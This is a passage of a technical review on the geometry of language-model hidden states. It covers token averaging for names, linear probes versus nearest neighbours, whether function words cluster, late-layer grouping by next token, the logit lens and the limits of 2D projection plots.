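Averaging over a name's tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the states at " New", " York" and " Zealand" have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The averages for "New York" and "New Zealand" then have a cosine of 0.5, only because the names share a token. The last token is the better choice in a decoder, though it has a similar weakness. "North Korea" and "South Korea" end in the same token, so their last-token states start from the same embedding, which explains some of their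 closeness. A fair comparison needs pairs such as "North Korea" and "North Carolina", which share a token but little meaning.

In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to the whole name, so averaging does less harm. Bommasani and colleagues compared four ways of combining the pieces of a word, including taking the average and taking the last piece, and the average gave the best results across models, including GPT-2. This may not hold for names, because the first piece of a rare word usually narrows down the word a lot, while " New" could begin hundreds of names.

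### Being near each other and sharing a direction

Many claims about how models represent places, people or dates come from linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the sum separates European cities from Asian ones, the model has a direction for the continent, but the hidden states for European cities aren't necessarily near each other.

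Imagine hidden states with three coordinates, one for continent, one for fashion and one for politics.

| City | Continent | Fashion | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Warsaw | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokyo | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hanoi | −1 | 0 | 3 |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate correctly sorts all four cities by continent. But every city's nearest neighbour is on the other continent, because the fashion coordinate is three times as large as the continent coordinate. Paris, for example, has a cosine of 0.8 with Tokyo and only 0.1 with Warsaw.

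Conversely, words in the same group can be nearest neighbours even when no linear probe can separate that group from another. Suppose, in two dimensions, the capitals are Paris at (5, 4), Rome at (4, 5), Tokyo at (−5, −4) and Seoul at (−4, −5), and the other cities are Lyon at (5, −4), Milan at (4, −5), Osaka at (−5, 4) and Busan at (−4, 5). Each city's nearest neighbour is in its own group, but no linear probe can separate the two groups. Paris and Tokyo have the same midpoint as Lyon and Osaka, (0, 0). A linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two endpoints, so both pairs must have the same average score. The probe therefore can't score both capitals above a threshold and both other cities below it.

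A shared direction that hardly affects the cosine can still affect the model's computation, because attention and the MLP first multiply the vector by learned matrices, which can amplify that direction. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from hidden states. This is evidence for shared directions, but it doesn't show which places are each other's nearest neighbours.

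A probe can also fit its training labels when the vectors contain no information about them. With 4,096 coordinates and a thousand cities, it has enough weights to reproduce almost any set of labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on cities left out of training is informative. Comparing nearest neighbours avoids this problem because it involves no training, but it misses any information that accounts for a small part of the vector.

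The difference between a country and its capital can also be the same vector for every pair, even when the two words in each pair aren't close. Suppose that "France" and "Germany" are vectors of length 1 at right angles, and that the model represents each capital as its country plus the same "capital city" vector, which has length 3 and is at right angles to both. "Paris" then has a cosine of 0.9 with "Berlin" but only 0.32 with "France", even though subtracting the "capital city" vector from "Paris" gives exactly "France".

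This would be the same pattern as with "cat", "rat" and "meow", where words of the same type are closer than words that are only associated. Whether real hidden states of names follow this pattern is an open question. Mittal and colleagues' figures for Paris and France can't answer it because they come from a single sentence. A test would put many capitals and countries in the same fixed prompt and compare, in every layer, each capital's cosine similarity to its own country with its similarity to other capitals.

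## Do function words form a group of their own?

Function words such as "the", "of" and "and" raise two separate questions: whether "the" stays close to other uses of "the", and whether these words lie near each other and apart from nouns and verbs.

Either can be true without the other. Suppose that, after mean-centring, each hidden state is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: one for the word's class, one for the word itself and one for its context. Let their lengths be 1, 0.3 and 2 for function words, and 0, 1.5 and 2 for nouns.

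| | Cosine with another use of the same word | Cosine with a different word of the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Function word | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Noun | 0.36 | 0 |

Here "the" is less similar to itself than a noun is, yet the function words form a group and the nouns don't.

### Is "the" close to other uses of "the"?

Ethayarajh found low self-similarity for "the" and "of" and attributed it to the variety of their contexts. Other very common words also have low self-similarity. The five words with the lowest self-similarity in ELMo were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to".

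Frequency could also be responsible. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines in BERT with human judgements and found that cosine understates how similar two uses of a frequent word are, even after controlling for the word's number of senses. They conjecture that the hidden states of frequent and rare words are arranged differently.

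A third possibility is that function words contribute shorter vectors. If "the" contributes a vector of length 0.5 and "dog" one of length 1, and context adds a vector of length 1 to each, self-similarity is 0.2 for "the" and 0.5 for "dog", even though context has moved both words by the same distance.

Measuring distances instead of angles helps to test this. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, enclosed each word's hidden states in BERT in the smallest sphere that contains them. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) summarises their finding that the sphere tends to be larger for frequent words. Short vectors alone wouldn't make the sphere larger. The sphere can only grow as occurrences are added, so the comparison is fair only if every word has the same number of them. Separating frequency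 from variety of contexts is harder, since a word that occurs more often also appears in more contexts.

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, provide evidence of what context adds to function words. They took 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties and, for each abstract, averaged the hidden states of only its determiners (words like "the" and "this"), pronouns and prepositions. They then used a simple classifier to predict the specialty from this average. In the early layers of two encoders, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa-large, it did far worse than a classifier that used nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Around layer 19, it did almost as well.

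So "the" in an abstract about cancer seems to carry some information about the topic, which would move it away from "the" in an abstract about the heart. But a single "the" may carry only a little. Averaging dozens of function words cancels much of what is particular to each one and keeps the topic information they share.

Different uses of "the" within one text may still stay close to each other. In documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words, Vallisa and colleagues also found each token's nearest neighbour in a given layer. They then ranked that neighbour among all tokens by how close it had been in the first layer. The average rank, divided by half the number of tokens, is close to 0 if the neighbours were already close in the first layer and close to 1 if the two layers are unrelated. Function words kept their early neighbours better than other words did in the encoders, but worse in the middle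 layers of two decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Repetition probably explains part of the encoder result. Suppose "the" occurs 60 times in a document of 1,200 words, and all 60 are each other's closest neighbours in the first layer. If the nearest neighbour of "the" in a later layer is any one of these, the average score is only 0.05. A noun that occurs once has no copies that could be its nearest neighbour. The low score for function words could therefore mean only that copies of "the" stay near each other, even if "of" and "and" are far away.

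For the decoders, Vallisa and colleagues suggest that the model can relate a determiner to its noun only after processing the noun, which comes later. But no layer of a decoder passes information from a later noun back to the hidden state at "the", so that state's new neighbours must depend on the preceding text, including what the model has inferred from it about upcoming words.

### Function words as "magnets"

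The most detailed evidence on the second question comes from a measure that uses both vector length and angle. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B to study 100 English paragraphs of about 200 words each, on subjects such as sport, medicine and politics.

Liu and colleagues pick one token in a paragraph, such as "the", and compute its cosine similarity with every token in the same layer. They then fit a straight line that predicts each token's vector length from its cosine with "the". The share of variation in length that the line explains, R², is the "magnet strength" of "the". If tokens that point the same way as "the" tend to have short vectors, the slope is negative and "the" is called a repelling magnet. If those tokens tend to have long vectors, "the" is an attracting magnet. Every model had magnets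 with strengths of 0.7 to 0.8 in either direction.

Because tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones, Liu and colleagues gave these models each paragraph twice in a row and measured only the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole paragraph through the first. This also excludes the first token of the text, whose vector is extremely long, from the calculation. However, the repeated text is unusual input, because the first copy already contains every next word in the second.

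Next, they labelled content words 1 and everything else 0, and correlated the label with signed magnet strength. In early layers the correlation reached 0.8, so function words were much more likely than content words to repel. The correlation declined with depth in all five models. Many magnets changed sign in the middle layers, and by the late layers the magnets no longer separated the two classes.

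A correlation between length and angle doesn't require a token to act on those around it, though the names "repelling" and "attracting" suggest that it does. Two made-up paragraphs show this, each with 50 function words and 50 content words. In the first, the function words share a direction of their own. In the second, all 100 tokens contain the same vector of length 1. Each token adds its own part to that vector, with length 0.5 for function words and 2 for content words. In both paragraphs, the parts that tokens don't share are at right angles to each other and to the shared part.

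| | Function words share a direction | All tokens share a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Length, function words | 1 | 1.12 |
| Length, content words | 2 | 2.24 |
| Raw cosine, two function words | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Raw cosine, function word and content word | 0 | 0.40 |
| Raw cosine, two content words | 0 | 0.20 |
| Magnet strength, function words | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Magnet strength, content words | +0.01 | −0.57 |
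| Cosine of two function words after mean-centring | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Short function-word vectors that point roughly the same way are enough to produce strong repelling magnets, even though no token in either paragraph affects any other. The function words form a group in the first paragraph, but in the second their vectors have nothing in common except being short, and their high cosine nearly disappears after centring. The second case also fits better with Liu and colleagues' finding of mostly repelling magnets in early layers, whatever the class of word. Repeating the measurement on centred vectors would help tell the two cases apart.

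*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) measured BERT's embeddings and independently found that frequent words have short vectors. These words lie close to the origin and are densely packed, while rare words lie farther out and are more scattered. The difference in length could also explain why the correlation declines with depth. A hidden state in an early layer still consists largely of the embedding, while later layers add more and more that is unrelated to the word's frequency.

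BERT's architecture gives a reason for the length and direction of a token's vector to be related, although Liu and colleagues see no clear one. BERT normalises the running vector itself, so the vector's length at the end of a layer depends only on its direction after normalisation and on the learned weight and offset for each coordinate. With two coordinates, weights of 2 and 0.5 and no offset, the normalised vector (1, 0) ends up with length 2 and (0, 1) with length 0.5. All tokens that point along the second coordinate will then have short vectors, and will count as repelling magnets if enough other tokens point elsewhere.

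Repelling magnets don't have to be function words either. In a BERT model trained to find a question's answer in a passage, the strongest repelling magnets in the last layer were the words of the answer, which make up less than 3% of the tokens. The measure seems to pick out any set of short, aligned vectors, which in early layers happen to be mostly function words.

### Removing the magnets from BERT

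Liu and colleagues tested whether BERT relies on these tokens. They trained one BERT model to label each word's part of speech and another to classify texts as positive or negative. They then replaced the vectors of strong magnets (R² above 0.5) with zeros, targeting repelling magnets in the first three layers and attracting ones in the last three. As a baseline, they zeroed the same number of random tokens. The table gives the accuracy after an intervention in each layer.

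| Layer | Part of speech, random tokens | Part of speech, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

They conclude that early repelling magnets matter for grammar and late attracting ones for meaning.

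If the vector at "the" is set to zero, a model labelling parts of speech has to infer from the surrounding words that the missing word is a determiner. Sentiment classification needs only one label per text, and "the" rarely affects it. We would therefore expect zeroing function words to hurt part-of-speech labelling more than sentiment classification, however their vectors are arranged.

The loss of the removed tokens' own labels can't fully explain the drop, because the random baseline removes just as many tokens and still leaves an accuracy of 0.74 in layer 1. For accuracy to fall to 0.07, the model must also have mislabelled most of the intact words. Function words may be essential context for labelling their neighbours, since the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective. Or the intervention may have removed the special markers BERT adds at the start and end of a text, which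 this analysis also counts as tokens. A better control would zero function words that are *not* strong magnets and score only the intact words. If accuracy fell just as far, the magnet property would be irrelevant to the drop.

The early magnets also hurt sentiment accuracy, which fell to 0.61 in layer 1. Guessing between two labels gives about 0.5, so the model kept only about a quarter of its original lead over guessing. The two tasks differ more clearly in layer 2.

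The part-of-speech scores for the late layers have a different problem. Liu and colleagues give the unmodified accuracy as 91.5% for parts of speech and 94.9% for sentiment, so part-of-speech accuracy apparently rose to exactly 94.9% after they removed tokens in layers 10 and 11. The two unmodified figures were probably swapped. If so, neither intervention changed accuracy in these layers, perhaps because the part-of-speech model had few or no strong attracting magnets there to remove. The result would then be weak evidence about whether grammar depends on late magnets.

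### Do function words occupy fewer dimensions?

Other studies compare the intrinsic dimension of the two classes of words, which is the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary. One way to estimate it is to compare a point's distances to its 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. The 128th is about 41% farther away than the 64th if the points lie on a flat sheet, but only about 3.5% farther if they fill a 20-dimensional cloud.

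In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) measured the dimensionality and isotropy of BERT and GPT-2 embeddings in several ways, using grammatically annotated English web text. Open-class words (nouns, verbs and other classes that readily gain new words) occupied more dimensions than short function words and varied more evenly across them. Longer tokens, and verbs and other predicates with several dependents, also occupied more dimensions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that rich meaning and a central role in the sentence shape the embedding space.

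A research proposal by Domenichelli reports a similar difference in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. Training the model to predict people's eye movements during reading largely removed the difference above about layer 6, so it isn't a fixed property of the two classes.

But open classes contain far more different words than closed ones, and Osman and colleagues show that this difference alone can produce the result. They first compared 10,000 nouns and 10,000 prepositions in context in Qwen3-8B, without controlling for the number of different words in each sample. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions.

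The estimate used each token's 128 nearest neighbours. Prepositions occurred about 230 times each on average, so all 128 neighbours of a common one like "of" could be other uses of "of". Nouns occurred about four times each, so at least 125 of a noun's neighbours had to be different nouns. The comparison was therefore between variation among the uses of a single preposition and variation across the whole class of nouns.

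Osman and colleagues then used 25 different words from each class, with 400 occurrences of each word. In both classes, all 128 neighbours could now be uses of the same word. The order reversed, and prepositions scored higher across the layers.

The matched result suggests that the uses of one preposition vary in more directions than the uses of one noun. This agrees with Ethayarajh's explanation that a word's representations vary more when it appears in more varied contexts. But the comparison covers only one model and doesn't match the words by their frequency in the training data, where "of" is far more common than almost any noun, so frequency could still account for part of the difference.

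The work of Domenichelli and colleagues has the same problem. Osman and colleagues point out that they did not control for the number of different words. Measures based on variance are also affected, because the average vectors of 43 prepositions can span at most 42 directions, while those of 2,600 nouns can span hundreds.

Vallisa and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting every token in a document count as a neighbour, whatever its class. They report that the dimension rises and falls earlier in the network around function words than around content words. Individual models follow this pattern less clearly. In Gemma, the dimension around function words peaks at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peak later. In Llama, all classes share a peak at layer 15, and particular classes have several more. In every model, the differences between classes narrow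 in the last layers.

They also trained a classifier to tell function words from content words using only the dimension around each token and the changes in its neighbours from layer to layer. With measurements from all four models combined, it was right 88% of the time, against 59% when they shuffled each token's measurements. With measurements from only one model, it reached about 80%.

The classifier was not given the words themselves, but it may have relied on how often each one repeats. A document contains dozens of copies of "the" but few of most nouns, and the number of copies affects both the local dimension and the neighbours. Predicting the class from the number of copies alone would show how much the geometry adds.

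Even a perfect score would not show that function words lie close together, because intrinsic dimension describes the shape of a set of points, not their location. Prepositions could be scattered among the nouns or far from them, whatever their intrinsic dimension.

### Frequency, position and punctuation

None of these results directly compares "the" with "of" and with nouns after centring, so whether function words cluster in the hidden states remains open. If a plot or a list of neighbours did show a cluster, word frequency would be the first explanation to rule out, because function words are the most common words in English.

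Words of similar frequency gather in the same regions. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found this in multilingual BERT for English, Spanish and Arabic, using 500 Wikipedia sentences per language. But frequent words were far from the origin and rare ones near it, the reverse of English BERT. We can use this difference to test whether the magnets come from the lengths of frequent words' vectors. If they do, function words in multilingual BERT should tend to be attracting instead of repelling.

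Frequency also affects words of the same grammatical class. Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that BERT distinguishes less well among South American and African countries than among North American and European ones, and traced such distortions to word frequency in the training data.

Comparing common content words, such as "time" and "people", with rare function words, such as "beneath" and "whereas", could separate the effect of frequency from that of grammar. If "beneath" is closer to "the" than "time" is, grammatical class matters beyond frequency. It might not be closer, since RoBERTa's embeddings of "within" and "alongside" were in a different cluster from those of "The" and "And". But those clusters also differ in capitalisation, so the test should use only lower-case words.

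Word position can also make function words appear to form a cluster. Domenichelli and colleagues found that a compact cluster of sentence-initial tokens drives GPT-2's anisotropy. English sentences often begin with "The", "It" or "In", so a sample that includes the first words of sentences would place many function words in this cluster, along with any nouns that open a sentence. If researchers feed in sentences one at a time, each first word is also the first token of the text, where attention sinks produce extremely long vectors. Comparing only words from the middle of sentences removes most of this effect.

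Punctuation marks are even more frequent than most function words, and some models also use them as attention sinks. Liu and colleagues count every token that isn't a content word as a function word, and their opening example lists the full stop alongside "The" and "was", but Vallisa and colleagues leave punctuation out. A correlation of 0.8 for "function words" could therefore be due largely to commas and full stops, and only separate scores for articles, prepositions and punctuation would show how much.

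## Do the last layers group tokens by the word that comes next?

In the last layer of a decoder, the hidden state at "the" is used only to score the next token. No later layer or other position uses it, so its closeness to the states at "of" or at other occurrences of "the" affects the output only through those scores.

### Why prediction could rearrange tokens

The training loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If h is the last hidden state after the final normalisation, the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

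w_next − Σ p_t w_t

where w_t is token t's row in the unembedding matrix and p_t is the probability the model gave to t. The state should move towards the row of the correct token and away from the average of the rows the model expected. Two positions with the same next token therefore have a reason to approach each other, whatever words stand there.

The sentence opening "He lives in London" will probably continue with a full stop, and "She moved from Paris" with "to". "I am afraid" and "We have run out" will probably both continue with "of". Suppose that, after mean-centring, each final word's hidden state is the sum of a meaning part and a prediction part, which represents the expected next token. The meaning parts of "London" and "Paris" have a cosine of 0.6, "afraid" and "out" have the same prediction part, and all other pairs of parts are at right angles. From the early layers to the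 late ones, the meaning parts shrink from length 1 to 0.3 and the prediction parts grow from 0.3 to 1.

| Pair | Next token | Cosine, early layer | Cosine, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London" and "Paris" | different | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "afraid" and "out" | same | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Real models need not group tokens this tightly. If a difference between two last-layer states hardly changes any token's score, it barely affects the loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it. Likewise, in the theory presented in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), contexts with the same set of possible next tokens collapse together only after projection onto a particular subspace, so cosine similarity in the full space could miss the collapse.

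Long contexts complicate the argument because almost none occurs twice, so each has only one recorded continuation. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found in *Structure Before Collapse* that hidden states still cluster by shared attributes early in training. For instance, a model can predict a rigid, medium-sized object after "Mary broke the". With enough capacity and training time, these clusters disappear and all the states end up equally far apart. Grouping by continuation may therefore depend on the model not having completely fitted its training text.

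BERT uses its last hidden state at each position to predict the original token there, not the next one. During training, that token may be left visible, masked or replaced by a random one. So there is no reason to expect "afraid" and "out" to move closer together in BERT's last layers just because "of" often follows both, while two masked positions that could both hold "Paris" should.

### Reading predictions from unfinished hidden states

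To find out when the next token becomes visible, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2's output step to the hidden states of every layer, as if each were the last. This method is now known as the logit lens. The post used the 48-layer GPT-2 and recorded each layer's top guess, the rank each layer gave to the model's final top guess, and the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

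KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), over all tokens t

In the examples, the early layers produced nonsense or shallow guesses, and by the middle layers the model's final guess usually ranked near the top. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later became the correct "oregressive". The current token was almost never the top guess, even in the first layers, so nostalgebraist suggested that the model discards its input immediately.

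An addendum weakens that claim. The original plots compared each layer's distribution with the final output. Comparing each layer with the input also showed a sudden jump after the input, but a far smaller one. A layer with no trace of the token need not have a high divergence from the input, though. Read through the lens, the embedding gives nearly all its probability to the token itself, so a layer that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a divergence of only about ln 50,257 = 10.8. The ranks are easier to interpret. Current tokens often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and "plasma" kept an especially good rank in a text that later repeats it. The current word therefore fades faster from the lens's output than from the hidden states, which fits with Osman and colleagues' finding that a word's nearest neighbours are mostly its own other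 uses until the later layers.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared this lens with a trained version in eight decoders from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trained lens applies a learned linear correction to each layer before the output step. The plain lens picked the model's final top token about 1% of the time in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3–10% in the middle layers and 30–50% in the last fifth. The trained lens picked that token between a fifth and a third of the time after just one layer.

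That early success doesn't require a sophisticated prediction. The current word alone narrows down the next one, so a linear map that turns "afraid" into "of" would often be right. The prediction lines up with the unembedding matrix in the last fifth of the layers, where the vectors that layers add grow up to ten times longer and concentrate in fewer directions. Tokens could plausibly regroup there, but Lombardo and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, and they tracked predictions rather than each token's neighbours.

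### One architecture, three training tasks

GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training task, so comparing them can't isolate the task's effect. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer network with the same data and starting weights on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in hidden words, and translating.

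They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted each layer's hidden states into 10,000 clusters. Then they estimated the mutual information between cluster and token, which measures how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token. Mutual information is highest when each cluster contains a single token and zero when every cluster contains the same mixture of tokens.

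In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In the model that fills in hidden words, information about the current token fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost information about the current token more slowly, and it never had to predict a word from a single hidden state.

A second test looked at the nearest neighbours of 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words. In the next-word model, the deeper the layer, the less often neighbours shared the previous word and the more often they shared the following word. Each word also had a grammatical label giving the kinds of phrase it combines with on its left and right. Neighbours' agreement on the left-hand part of the label rose at first, then fell as their agreement on the right-hand part rose. The model has to predict the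 right-hand part because it depends on words that aren't yet in the input.

Voita and colleagues also combined each word's occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words closest to it in the embeddings. In one such group, the occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the next-word and translation models but separated in the model that fills in hidden words. This mixing brings related words closer together, since "is" and "was" can often precede the same words.

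This is the best evidence that the training task causes the late regrouping, because the task was the main thing that varied. The result held across datasets, languages and random starting weights. But these networks, with six layers and a few million training sentences, were much smaller than current language models and trained on far less text. Also, the mixing of "is" and "was" in the translation network can't come from next-word prediction, so that example alone doesn't show that prediction is the cause.

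### Angle and length in three current decoders

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, looked for the same change in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first located it with prompts such as "Four months from January is", using all 144 combinations of month and interval.

To change the input, they added the difference between the average hidden states of, say, "February" and "January" at the position of "January". To change the answer, they added the difference between the average states for two predicted months at the last position. Changing the input worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked mainly in the last third. They found the same pattern with days of the week and clock times, and conclude that a decoder first processes context and then forms a prediction.

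Part of this switch would happen in any decoder. The answer is read from the last position, so a change at "January" can affect it only if attention in a later layer carries the change there. After the last attention step, the change has no effect. But the architecture doesn't require the switch to come about two-thirds of the way through.

For ordinary text, they used sets of 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles, each ending in a full stop. In every layer, they measured the angle and the Euclidean distance between each pair of hidden states. They then computed the rank correlation between these distances and the KL divergence, summed over both directions, between the model's final predictions at the two positions. A positive correlation means that closer tokens tend to have more similar predictions.

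| Tokens compared | Measure | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final full stops | angle | positive | more strongly positive |
| The final full stops | Euclidean distance | positive | more strongly positive |
| Fourth tokens from the end, usually different words | angle | about zero | positive |
| Fourth tokens from the end, usually different words | Euclidean distance | between negative and zero | rising from negative towards zero |

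The third row comes closest to answering this section's question. In early layers, the angle between two different words is unrelated to how similar their next-word predictions are, but in late layers, words at a smaller angle tend to have more similar predictions. The correlation is over all pairs, so it doesn't show whether a token's nearest neighbours share its continuation.

Distance and angle can disagree when states differ in length. Two last-layer states of lengths 1 and 3 that point the same way are 2 apart, but they produce the same prediction because the final normalisation removes length. Two states of length 1 at an angle of 60° are only 1 apart, but they can produce different predictions. The states for full stops probably have similar lengths, so distance and angle rank pairs of them in much the same way.

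The result of the shuffled-word control is harder to explain. Angle had no consistent relation to prediction in shuffled text, although the model applies the same output step to it. Angle therefore seems to be a useful guide to predictions in ordinary text but not a general code for them.

Haim and McNamee then varied direction and length separately in the calendar prompts. In the late layers, the prediction changed when they gave the last position the average direction for another answer and kept its length the same. Changing only the length had almost no effect in any layer. They suggest that length works like softmax temperature, making the prediction more or less certain without changing which token is most likely.

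This explanation leaves out the final normalisation, which means that doubling the length of the last hidden state changes neither the model's prediction nor its certainty. Doubling the length in an earlier layer roughly halves the relative weight of what later layers add, which could affect the output. But the test only rescaled each state to the average length for another month, which was probably a small change because the prompts are nearly identical. The test is good evidence that direction matters, but only weak evidence that length in earlier layers doesn't matter.

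### Can predictions diverge while hidden states converge?

In the study of ambiguous words described earlier, Scott and colleagues report that two uses of "bank" with different continuations partly converge in the late layers, where their predictions differ most. If late angles tracked predictions, the two uses should end up far apart. Scott and colleagues used the logit lens to get a prediction from every layer. Some KL values for Llama and Qwen were infinite, so the table gives ranks from 0 to 1 for those two models.

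| Two uses of an ambiguous word | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, KL divergence (mean) | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KL divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, KL divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, cosine distance between scores (median) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The late KL values look too large to be real differences in prediction. A value of 16.45 means the tokens the model predicts after one use are typically about 14 million times less likely after the other. But GPT-2 small would surely give a comma or "and" a reasonable probability after either use of most nouns.

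Vector length is a likely explanation. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each hidden state by the unembedding matrix and applying the softmax, with no normalisation in between. If their software did the same, longer vectors would produce more extreme probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, with scores of (1, 0) after one use and (0, 1) after the other, the KL divergence is 0.46. Making both vectors ten times longer raises it to about 10, although the angle between them stays the same. Infinite values in Llama's last layers, where the distributions put almost all their probability on one token, would also fit this explanation.

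The last row of the table supports it. Cosine distance between the two sets of scores ignores length, and it also falls in Llama's late layers. In Qwen it drops from 0.71 in the middle layers to 0.61. It keeps rising only in GPT-2. So in two of the three models, much of the contrast between converging states and diverging predictions depends on using KL divergence.

It is also unclear which position the predictions came from. The researchers kept only pairs with a KL divergence above 0.5, but "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" passed in all three models. The hidden states at "pen" are identical, so the divergence there has to be zero. The researchers must have selected pairs using predictions from another position, perhaps the end of the sentence. If the layer-by-layer predictions also came from there, the study compares hidden states at one position with predictions at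 another.

The swapping experiment described earlier does not use the lens, because the model finishes its computation after each swap. The later the swap, the more closely the new top ten tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the hidden state.

| Share of the top ten that matches | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
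| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues chose these 66 to 86 pairs per model so that the two sentences in each pair shared fewer than 40% of their top tokens before the swap. The early swaps therefore changed the prediction little, and the late ones replaced nearly all of it. These results don't show that the late states had converged.

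Closeness doesn't prove that a model treats two tokens alike. Suppose that, after the final normalisation, two tokens have the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.99. If the unembedding rows for the two candidate next tokens are (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), the first state gives the first candidate a probability of 98%, and the second state gives it 2%. The cosine is high because the states share a large first coordinate, which has no effect on either candidate's score.

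### What else could change the last layers

The last layers also lower the scores of some tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models and counted the MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens and those that lower them. Neurons that raise scores were most common around 85% of the way through the layers. In the final layers, neurons that lower scores outnumbered them, and the vectors the MLPs added were longest. In some Pythia models, the lens's predictions also became less certain at the end.

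Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers remove features the model no longer needs and adjust its confidence. If that adjustment adds a similar vector at most positions, raw cosines rise for all pairs, even if the layers don't group tokens by the word that comes next. Mean-centring would remove the shared part of the adjustment, but if its size varies from token to token, the variation that remains could group positions by how certain the model is instead of by what it predicts.

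The final normalisation, which comes after the last layer, can also rearrange tokens because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For example, the states (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88. Weights of 0.25 and 1 turn them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at a right angle. (The normalisation also divides by length, but this doesn't change the cosine.) A last-layer result can therefore depend on whether the hidden states come from before or after this step. A small weight on a large coordinate is also one way that rogue dimensions can dominate cosine similarity while barely affecting predictions, an effect Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2.

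Prediction is still the best explanation for some of the late regrouping. Voita and colleagues got a different arrangement when they changed the training task, and the angles in three much larger decoders support the same explanation. But prediction can't be the only thing that organises the last layers, since Timkey and van Schijndel also found that averaged late states match human judgements of word similarity once standardisation has removed the rogue dimensions.

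Grouping by meaning and grouping by next word overlap. "Paris" and "London" fit into the same sentences and often come before the same words, so a model that grouped tokens in its last layer only by what comes next would still put many related words close together. Finding "London" near "Paris" in the last layers is therefore evidence of shared meaning only if the two have different likely next words.

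## What can a two-dimensional plot of hidden states show?

A two-dimensional plot of hidden states may show "Paris" beside "London" at one layer and far from it at the next. To draw such a plot, software has to reduce each hidden state from hundreds or thousands of coordinates to two. The usual projection methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and each distorts the data in a different way.

### Why every flat plot distorts distances

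Four tokens can all be equally far from each other in three or more dimensions, but a two-dimensional plot can show at most three points that way. The best plot of four such tokens is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. Each token then seems to have two near neighbours and one far one, although all the true distances are the same.

More tokens make this worse. If 100 points on a page are all at least 1 apart, the discs of radius 0.5 around them can't overlap, and they cover so much area that two of the points must be at least 9 apart.

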